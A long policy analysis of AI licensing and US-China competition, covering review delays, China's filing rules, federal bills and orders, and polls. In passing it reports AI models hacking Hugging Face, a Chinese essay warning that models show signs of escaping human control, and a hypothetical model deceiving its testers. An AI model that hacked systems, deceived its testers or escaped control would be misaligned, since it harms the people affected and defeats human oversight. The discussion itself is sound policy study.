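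A review of a finished model delays its release, but the developer can train the next model during the review. Unless the law also restricts internal use, its researchers can use the finished model to help with that work. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) distinguishes rules that block release, internal use or further training. The post favors a wait before internal use but would let training continue, partly because developers who had to stop training for each test would submit fewer versions of a model for testing.

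Suppose the United States leads by seven months, Tarn takes four months to train each model, and each review takes one month. If training continues during reviews, every American release comes a month late and the lead in released models settles at six months. If Tarn must wait for approval before it starts the next model, it loses another month each time. Seven models later, after

7 × (4 + 1) = 35 months,

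the lead is gone, assuming Chinese developers keep up their pace. The critics' argument is therefore much stronger against a license to train than against a license to release.

The American lead over China is far longer than the 13-day preview of GPT-5.6, the 19-day loss of Fable 5 or the 30 days that the June order allows. But a single 11-month review, like the FDA's, would use up the whole lead in released models.

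Holding back a release for review also has the indirect drawbacks that Ball describes, but it delays the developers who would have copied the model too. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found in November that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". If so, the American lead shrinks by less than the length of the review.

### What Anthropic's delay can show

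*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining, the long first stage of making a model, will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the pause.

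Making researchers wait before they can use a new model has a larger effect, because it keeps them from their best tool. But as Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Limiting the computing power used to improve models would slow progress more. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a cap of 15 percent in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. The company in their example uses 64 percent of its computing power for such research.

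| Restriction | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait before research use | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait before research use | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day wait before research use | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15 percent cap on computing for capabilities research, from January 2027 | Rapid self-improvement by AI | About a year |

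These forecasts are not independent of one another. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, and Larsen and Dean wrote for the same organization, which wants a much longer slowdown. Nobody has yet measured how any of these restrictions affects a real developer's progress.

Anthropic's case suggests that a developer can postpone a training run without falling far behind in research, but it does not show how a mandatory delay would affect the national lead. Anthropic's American competitors could keep working, so the best American model might arrive on time even if Anthropic's was late. Anthropic also chose when to stop, and may have picked a time when waiting would do little harm. A regulator might not. Anthropic could also lose customers during a six-week delay, even if its technology barely fell behind.

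A pause by several leading companies would be better evidence. OpenAI has disclosed that it paused training its most capable models in September, according to Parekh. American models still led in December, but a few months is too short to tell whether the pause narrowed the gap.

### How bad would it be to lose the lead?

The investor Marc Andreessen called a Chinese victory the "single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against AI safety regulation, quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Amodei argues that a country with powerful AI could put millions of expert-level systems to work on strategy, weapons and intelligence, and he compares a country three years behind to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

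But three years is at least four times the current gap. A lead of a few months would matter that much only if it grew, which could happen if AI systems began to improve their successors very quickly. Rapid self-improvement is also what Amodei most wants to slow down, because people might lose control of it. Rushing to keep a small lead would therefore be especially dangerous in the same scenario that makes the lead most valuable.

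In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks which capabilities count, how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, and why factories, energy and alliances would stop mattering. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told senators that China's manufacturing and defense base is more than twice as large as America's, and that in 2024 China added over ten times as much generating capacity as the United States did. A small lead in models may not outweigh those advantages. But the same figures could also support the opposite conclusion, that a country behind in factories and electricity needs its lead in AI more.

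The comparison also depends on how likely a catastrophe is without licensing. Suppose an AI catastrophe and losing the lead would be equally bad. If licensing cut the yearly chance of catastrophe from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent, it would be worthwhile only if it raised the yearly chance of losing the lead by less than 0.05 percentage points, and even a short delay might raise it by more than that. If licensing instead cut the chance of catastrophe from 4 percent to 2 percent, it could raise the chance of losing the lead by almost two percentage points and still be worthwhile. People who agree about China can therefore disagree about licensing because they disagree about how dangerous the models are.

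### Can licensing protect the lead?

The best argument for licensing based on competition with China is that it could prevent theft. A spy who copied a model's parameters would give China in one night what it would otherwise need months to build. Amodei wants frontier developers to meet strong security standards, test their defenses with simulated attacks and work with the government against the most capable attackers. A license for training could impose those duties before the model exists. Without this requirement, a company might spend too little on security, because much of the harm from a theft would fall on the rest of the country.

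This kind of security does not stop distillation, because a competitor can distill a model with only a customer's access. A license could require developers to check who their customers are and watch for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic already bars companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they operate, and Chhabra said in December 2025 that no other frontier developer did so.

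Supporters also argue, with less evidence, that tested products would win more customers abroad. The House Committee on Homeland Security found that Americans adopt Chinese models because of their cost, near-frontier performance and ease of customization. It compares these models to Huawei network equipment, which small American carriers kept buying after a 2012 congressional warning because it was affordable and worked. A safety license might matter more to a foreign bank or hospital than to a start-up looking for the lowest price. But foreign customers who relied on Fable 5 lost it overnight in June when officials used export law, and a license that officials could use the same way might drive foreign customers away.

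#### Spending a lead on safety

Export controls offer another way to reconcile licensing with competition, because if they kept China further behind, American developers could use some of the extra time for testing. Chhabra testified that the best American-designed AI chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that their makers produced perhaps 100 times as many. In a paper published in May 2026, Anthropic argued that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. According to the summary in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* (2026), closing the remaining loopholes could secure an advantage through 2028.

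If tighter controls lengthened the American lead from seven months to 12, American developers could spend the extra five months on safety and still be seven months ahead of China. No company could safely do this alone, because its American competitors would overtake it. A licensing law would help by making all of them spend those months on safety at the same time.

More restrictions on chips might lengthen the lead over China by less than their supporters expect. Chhabra's chip figures suggest that the hardware advantage is far larger than the few months' gap between models, so Chinese developers have evidently found ways to compensate, such as distillation. Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but that is longer than the whole current lead. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls, since they hold back its Chinese competitors.

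### Amodei's position and its critics

Amodei uses competition with China to argue for regulating AI development rather than stopping it. In the November essay, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also proposes legislation there and supports continued export controls and talks with China about safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarizes the essay's answer to the argument about China as being that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also supports three bills to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

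The power to block models that Amodei proposes would extend to training. A government agency could stop a training run if a model's abilities had outgrown its safeguards, a power Parekh describes as close to "a license to train". By the arithmetic above, this is the type of license whose delays could add up, but only if officials stopped runs often or reviewed them slowly.

Within a day of Amodei's September call to slow down, the leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it, according to *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. The title of *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) states the competitive objection. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if governments limited computing power, although a power to block individual models would reduce demand less directly.

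Other critics think Amodei concedes too much to competition. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares a 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when he wants to stop the car. Lifland expects that making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than any lead over China, so an American slowdown alone could not reduce the risk enough.

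The modeled delays count against both Leavy's and Amodei's arguments, because a 14-day wait would help China only slightly and add little time for safety work. Karpf instead objects that the industry should not police itself at all. A license from a public agency would meet part of that objection, as long as the companies did not write its terms.

### Is China in the same race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, disputes how Leavy and Amodei both describe competition with China. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argues that there is little evidence that the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence first. He argues that Chinese policy has concentrated on using AI throughout the economy, and that American talk of a race could help to start one.

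Chhabra's testimony offers some evidence on the other side, quoting Xi Jinping telling the Communist Party's leadership in April 2025 to "face up to the gap" and "firmly seize the initiative" in AI. His remarks show a determination to compete in the underlying technology, but not a plan to build superintelligence first. Chinese companies may also try to build frontier AI for their own reasons, whatever the government's priorities.

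If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that China's government is not racing toward the same goal, a delay of a month or two is less dangerous than critics of licensing suppose. The United States could still lose customers and some military advantage, but those losses would be gradual, and Congress could shorten the reviews if it saw them happening.

### Proposals for a deal

If the United States and China both slowed AI development, safety and competition would conflict much less. During a state visit in September, the White House and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the agreement and wants wider coordination while the United States keeps its export controls.

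In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) doubt that China would accept an agreement that left it permanently in second place. They argue that the United States should use the threat of throttling to get a deal that slows both countries. Export controls are an obvious way to do this, but they would give the United States leverage only if American officials were willing to relax them in return for something. That would be hard to reconcile with Amodei's aim of keeping the chip controls in place.

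Lifland would start with an American pause in AI research to buy time and show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume work as slowly as they could without losing. The AI Futures Project's longer plan, which Axios' *First look* (2026) describes, would delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread power among more companies and countries. If the United States paused first, China might use the time to catch up and then have less reason to agree.

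Any deal with China needs a way to verify that both sides are complying, since a country could hide a training run or keep a new model secret. Both governments must also be able to control their own developers. The president cannot credibly promise China that American companies will slow down if no law lets officials stop them. Licensing would give officials that power, and negotiators could use its inspection records as a starting point for verification.

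### What China requires before launch

China already has something close to a license for public AI services. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect in August 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing from any company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes most chatbots. The process works roughly as follows:

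1. The company tests its training data and its model's answers against a technical standard, or hires someone to do so.
2. It submits the results, its data sources, its rules for labeling data and its list of blocked keywords to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator.
3. Provincial officials check the file and may test the model themselves.
4. The national office carries out its own review and can ask for changes.
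5. If the regulator is satisfied, it publishes the filing, and the company displays the filing number in its product.

China's 2024 testing guidelines, which a national standard has since replaced, required at least 90 percent of a model's answers to a sample of 1,000 or more questions to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. Many of the prohibited answers were political, such as calls to overthrow the state. A model could pass without anyone checking whether it might escape human control.

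The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and 611 by November 2025. Another 306 applications, built on models that had already gone through the process, needed only a simpler local registration. Early applicants could wait months. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the whole public until the end of August.

Before launching an AI service to the public in China, a company needs what Chinese law calls a filing. The regulator can withhold it, so it works as a license, much as the American "registration" of pesticides does. The rules do not cover research, internal use or services closed to the Chinese public, and companies do not need permission to train models. Chinese developers narrowed the gap with the United States while these rules were in force, so requiring approval before launch evidently does not prevent rapid progress. This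 is weaker evidence of how such a requirement would affect the leading country, which has nobody ahead of it to copy.

### Subsidies, export controls and the Qiushi essay

Chinese governments also pay for AI development. In March 2024 the Financial Times reported that at least 17 cities had promised computing vouchers, typically worth $140,000 to $280,000, to help start-ups rent processing power. In July 2025 Shanghai announced a further 600 million yuan (about $84 million) of vouchers. Some provinces have cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centers that use Chinese chips. The House Committee on Homeland Security says that state policy and capital support the worldwide distribution of Chinese open-weight models.

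In October 2026 China proposed a license for exporting AI. The draft covers 23 technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. The American order against Anthropic in June was stricter in this respect, because it blocked foreigners' access to models running on the company's own systems. China's draft exempts technology that is already public, and the commerce ministry said most AI would remain freely exportable. Until the list is final, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

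The following month, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research organization, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay doesn't commit China to any policy, and China could use such warnings to encourage an American slowdown. But the essay makes it harder to claim that China's leaders would never discuss the danger, and American negotiators can quote it.

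China therefore has both a license and generous support, but the two are only loosely connected. Vouchers help pay for training, which comes before the filing, so a developer can apparently receive them without passing a safety review. A company that fails to get its filing loses access to the Chinese public, which is a strong reason to comply even without a subsidy. Developers get the cheap electricity only if they use Chinese chips.

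## How does talk of a race change the rules that are written?

American politicians and companies often present AI policy as a contest with China over who leads. This race framing could change what the rules contain and who supports them, whether or not the argument behind it is sound. Since 2023, federal texts have focused more on cyberattacks, weapons and theft, though race framing is only one likely cause. Its effect on voters seems small, because most of them want both an American lead and strict rules.

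### Which harms the texts name

The licensing framework that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published in September 2023 named China and Russia as adversaries and proposed export controls to keep advanced models and chips from them. But most of it dealt with harm to Americans at home. Under the text from Senator Blumenthal's office, people would have been able to sue when AI violated their privacy or civil rights, and to ask a human to review a decision an AI system had made against them. The framework would also have restricted generative AI for children and prohibited sexual deepfakes of real people. The licensing body would have reported on AI's effects on employment.

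The *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* covered much less. Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, and independent Angus King introduced it in December 2024. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Hassan's office, says that the bill "deals exclusively" with national security. It lists chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats.

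Suppose Tarn wanted to release its larger model, trained with 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the bill's threshold of 10^26. Under the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), the procedure would be:

1. A new office in the Commerce Department designs an evaluation. It measures how much the model adds to what a person could do without any frontier model.
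2. Tarn runs the evaluation and sends the office the results, with written notice that it wants to release the model.
3. The under secretary who heads the office may open a review, which must end within 90 days.
4. If Tarn's safeguards against the five threats are insufficient, the under secretary may prohibit the release and must explain why.
5. Tarn can ask for a second review and can appeal to the Commerce Secretary. Each step may take another 90 days.

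If Tarn used each step in turn, it could wait 270 days, or about nine months. That is as long as the largest recent estimates of the lead that, according to its title, the bill is meant to preserve. Knowingly releasing a prohibited model could bring up to ten years in prison.

This power is strong but not quite a license, because Tarn could launch without anyone's approval if the under secretary opened no review. The bill also doesn't expressly require Tarn to wait for a review to finish, though the Commerce Secretary could set timelines by regulation.

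The office could require tests only for the five threats. If Tarn's model rejected job applicants because of their race, or deceived Tarn's own testers, the office could not block it unless officials connected the fault to one of those threats. Because of this limit, MacKenzie was too generous in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* when welcoming the bill as protection against misaligned models as well as misuse.

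The first line of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described the United States as racing for "global dominance" in AI. According to Transformer, the plan called for removing regulatory barriers, building data centers faster, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government. It also directed federal evaluators to test frontier models for national security risks, but it directed NIST, the standards agency, to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk.

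A month earlier, the Commerce Department had renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The department told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems. The change was less abrupt than the loss of the word "safety" makes it look. The institute had already set up a group for national security testing in November 2024, under President Biden, and it kept testing American models after the renaming.

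The Federal Register text of Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, refers to America's "global AI dominance" and to theft by "adversaries", but doesn't mention China. The order's tests measure only hacking ability. The Congressional Research Service observes that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

| Text | Harms it names | Conditions on developers | What stays secret | What companies receive |
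|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Privacy, civil rights, elections, children, employment, security | License, testing, incident reports | Little; public database of models and failures | No stated benefit |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, 2024 | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats | Government-designed test, security standards, possible ban on release | Companies' sensitive information | Possible technical help |
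| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Mainly loss of American leadership; some security risks | No license or compulsory review before release | Not applicable | Fewer rules, faster permits, more government business |
| Executive Order 14409, 2026 | Cyberattacks, theft, computer crime | None that is compulsory | Tests and thresholds | Advice on whether a model is covered; protection of trade secrets |

### Why the list became shorter

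The dates fit the claim that talk of a race narrows rules, but whether a text mentions China does not predict how narrow it is. The 2023 framework mentions China and has the longest list of harms, while the order has one of the shortest lists and never mentions China.

Fear of China can also push rules in two directions. The fear that China will steal a model or attack with it is a reason to control American developers more tightly, at least over security, while the fear that China will overtake them is a reason to leave them alone. The Dominance Act relied mostly on the first fear, so it listed few harms but granted strong powers. The Action Plan relied mostly on the second and proposed few duties of any kind.

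Other causes could have produced much of this change. A president cannot create a right to sue by executive order, so the 2026 text could not have matched the 2023 framework on civil rights. The Trump administration opposed diversity programs across the government and might have dropped discrimination as a concern of AI policy even without a rival abroad. The sponsors of the Dominance Act deliberately chose to focus on extreme risks, perhaps because members of both parties could agree about them.

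The narrowing of federal proposals has also partly reversed. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, members of Congress wrote bills that cover loss of human control, even though talk of a race continued. But the July version of the FRONTIER Act leaves discrimination and invasions of privacy out of its definition of catastrophic risk, so the wider concerns of 2023 have not returned to the main federal proposals for frontier models.

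### The order President Trump refused to sign

The June order is the best-documented case of race framing changing a particular text. On May 20 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch the president sign the order the next day. It canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026).

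President Trump postponed signing an AI security order that he said "could have been a blocker", according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026). He told reporters that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had called him that morning and reportedly argued that a voluntary review could become de facto licensing, slow American developers and let China take the lead. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to the president between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026).

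The draft was an odd target for this argument because developers could have declined to take part. The text, published in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, already contained a clause that the section could not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

China may also have been a public reason for postponing the signing when the decision had other causes. One of Axios' sources said the president "just hates regulation". Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reports that, according to some of its sources, several chief executives could not attend.

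Twelve days after the canceled ceremony, the president signed a revised version in private. Senior aides had persuaded him that the administration could not put off a framework indefinitely, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found two notable differences. The maximum length of the government's preview of a model fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. The Commerce Secretary also gained a formal place in the consultations. The harms, the classified tests and the clause about licensing stayed the same.

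Politico called the shorter preview the industry's "latest victory", according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, considered it a minor victory and said that Sacks had "lost the war", because nearly the same document had become policy. Cooksey's reading fits the text of the order better. Still, the cut from 90 days to 30 affected the part of the order most likely to delay a release. Ninety days is more than 40 percent of a seven-month lead, while 30 days is about 14 percent.

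There was also a practical argument for a shorter preview, unrelated to China. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, who noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. With a 90-day preview, CAISI could have had all six to examine at once.

#### What Mythos changed

Talk of a race cannot explain why the administration wanted to review models. In January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Sacks praised the president for revoking Biden's order on AI, which he said had "hamstrung" American companies. He made much the same argument in May 2026, but by then the administration had spent weeks planning reviews because of Mythos.

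The Commerce Department then restricted Anthropic's models in June, going far beyond either version of the order. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without an orderly process, the next emergency would be "a recipe for overreach". In both cases a new danger moved policy toward control within weeks, even though officials were as worried about China as before. The race argument affected how long the voluntary preview lasted but did not stop the government from intervening.

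### What voters do with the argument

The best way to test race framing would be to describe the same licensing law to everyone in a survey, mention China to a random half, and compare support between the two halves. No such experiment seems to have been published.

The closest is several years old. In 2018 researchers surveyed 2,000 American adults, all of whom read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes how they assigned some people at random to read one of three short news articles:

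- A security official urged the country to invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war.
- The physicist Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and called for using AI for the good of all people.

The researchers then asked whether the United States should spend more on military AI, and whether it should cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some American advantages. The message about staying ahead had little effect on the answers. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more military AI spending by 27 percent.

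This is weak evidence about licensing because the survey had no questions about regulation. Everyone, including the people who saw no article, had also read about the arms race before answering. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding an argument about staying ahead, and that effect could be small even if the first mention of China had a large one.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found in an experiment with 2,142 Americans that positive messages about AI's environmental effects reduced support for regulating AI. A message about China might also reduce support, but their experiment doesn't show by how much.

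#### Polls that mention the trade-off

In April 2026, pollsters asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI regulation and keeping the lead over China. A majority preferred stricter regulation even if China might take the lead, according to Swartz in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more of them favored regulation than opposed it.

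Many voters care whether the United States leads in AI. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats thought it important for the country to be the world leader. In a Gallup poll, 79 percent of adults wanted the country to have more advanced AI than other countries, while 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans wanted to maintain rules for safety and data security. Many people evidently think the country can have both. Support for stricter rules might be lower if a particular law had visibly caused the United States to lose its lead.

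The AI Policy Institute, which favors a cautious approach to AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), allows a rough comparison between safety wording and security wording.

| Proposal | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 72% | 72% |
| A formal review before release | 64% | 66% |
| Government national security testing | 56% | 65% |
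| Export controls on AI to adversaries | 61% | 72% |

Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support the two security proposals. But national security testing was less popular than safety testing in both parties, by seven points among Republicans and 16 among Democrats. The questions also differed in other ways, so the security label may not be the cause. Still, the result is little evidence that testing needs that label to win over Republican voters.

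A real accident may persuade people more than either label. Engagious, a research firm, asked conservative and liberal focus groups to rate messages moment by moment with a dial. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), says that in July, warnings from AI executives did not convince conservatives that AI could be catastrophic. In August the firm replaced those warnings with an account of the Hugging Face hack and saw a "sizable persuasive effect". It also changed other parts of the script, and focus groups are small, so the comparison is only suggestive. Some conservative men still worried that American rules would not bind China. Most of them wanted a binding international agreement, which is different from wanting American companies left unregulated.

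### Who uses the argument, and for what

Talk of a race may influence lobbyists and officials more than voters. Companies have used it against regulation since at least 2018, when Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technology such as facial recognition could leave America behind China. Transformer reported that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid in 2024 for a website claiming that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran similar advertisements in 2025 and opposed a patchwork of state laws.

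Advocates also use the race argument for purposes unrelated to safety rules. OpenAI's comments on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in a request for looser copyright limits on training data. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, finds that industry and national security figures also use the race to resist antitrust and privacy rules.

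Political groups on both sides of the argument raised large sums for the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political fund started by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favored the industry's agenda. It promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic later supported some of the same bills, so the industry does not divide neatly into supporters and opponents of regulation.

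Companies that see AI as a race with China disagree about how to win it. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chips for China, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology widely. Samm Sacks of New America, a research organization, told Transformer, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The Biden administration used competition with China to justify export controls, and the Trump administration used it to justify spreading American products around the world.

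Talk of a race has not united Republicans on AI oversight. In May, days before the canceled signing of an executive order on AI, Steve Bannon, a longtime ally of the president, and more than 60 other conservatives asked him to require tests of advanced models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed, and he had also written that the real threat to AI safety was letting another country set the global standard, so belief in a race does not determine someone's view of oversight. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), citing Politico, describes three camps among the president's staff, one of which wanted lighter rules to compete with China.

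The race argument also did not win the industry its main request in Congress, which was to override state AI laws. Republican opposition helped defeat that effort in 2025, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. The industry began lobbying harder for the override within about a day of the June 2026 order, but Congress had still not passed it by December.

### Can security arguments produce good safety rules?

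The Dominance Act is the best example of security arguments winning support for strong rules. Two Republicans sponsored the bill, which included a power to prohibit a model's release, when few in their party wanted new AI regulation. Senators behind the bill had promised in an earlier outline to "protect America's competitive edge" (Senator Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). Safety advocates accepted this framing. The Center for AI Policy, which had drafted a much broader permit law earlier that year, praised the bill as the first in Congress to provide robust oversight of frontier AI (*CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*).

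The senators introduced the bill about two weeks before that Congress ended, and it lapsed without a vote. The bill shows that security arguments can attract sponsors from both parties, but not that they can get a law passed.

Even the June order may help future regulators. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) argues that the order rejects an "FDA for AI" while building some of what mandatory oversight would need. A licensing agency could use the classified tests and the government's experience with previews.

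The opposing case is that security arguments let government appear to regulate AI without addressing most people's problems. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the result a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which officials and companies give up domestic protection for the sake of the race. Testing whether a model can attack a power grid does not help someone who loses a job because a hiring system built on the same model is biased. Security also gives officials a reason for secrecy, as with the June order's classified tests.

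Race framing can weaken safety efforts in China as well. Samm Sacks of New America was in Shanghai for an AI conference when the Trump administration released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line about dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safeguards. One remark is weak evidence, but if it is typical, American talk of a race could make Chinese restraint less likely and so strengthen the case against American restraint.

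A security bill could be broader than the Dominance Act. That bill required its office to study unforeseen dangers from advanced AI within three years and every two years after that, but gave it no power to act on the results. Congress could let such an office add a new danger to its list after publishing its evidence and hearing from developers. The sponsors would keep their focus on extreme risks, and the office could respond to a danger such as loss of control without waiting for another law.
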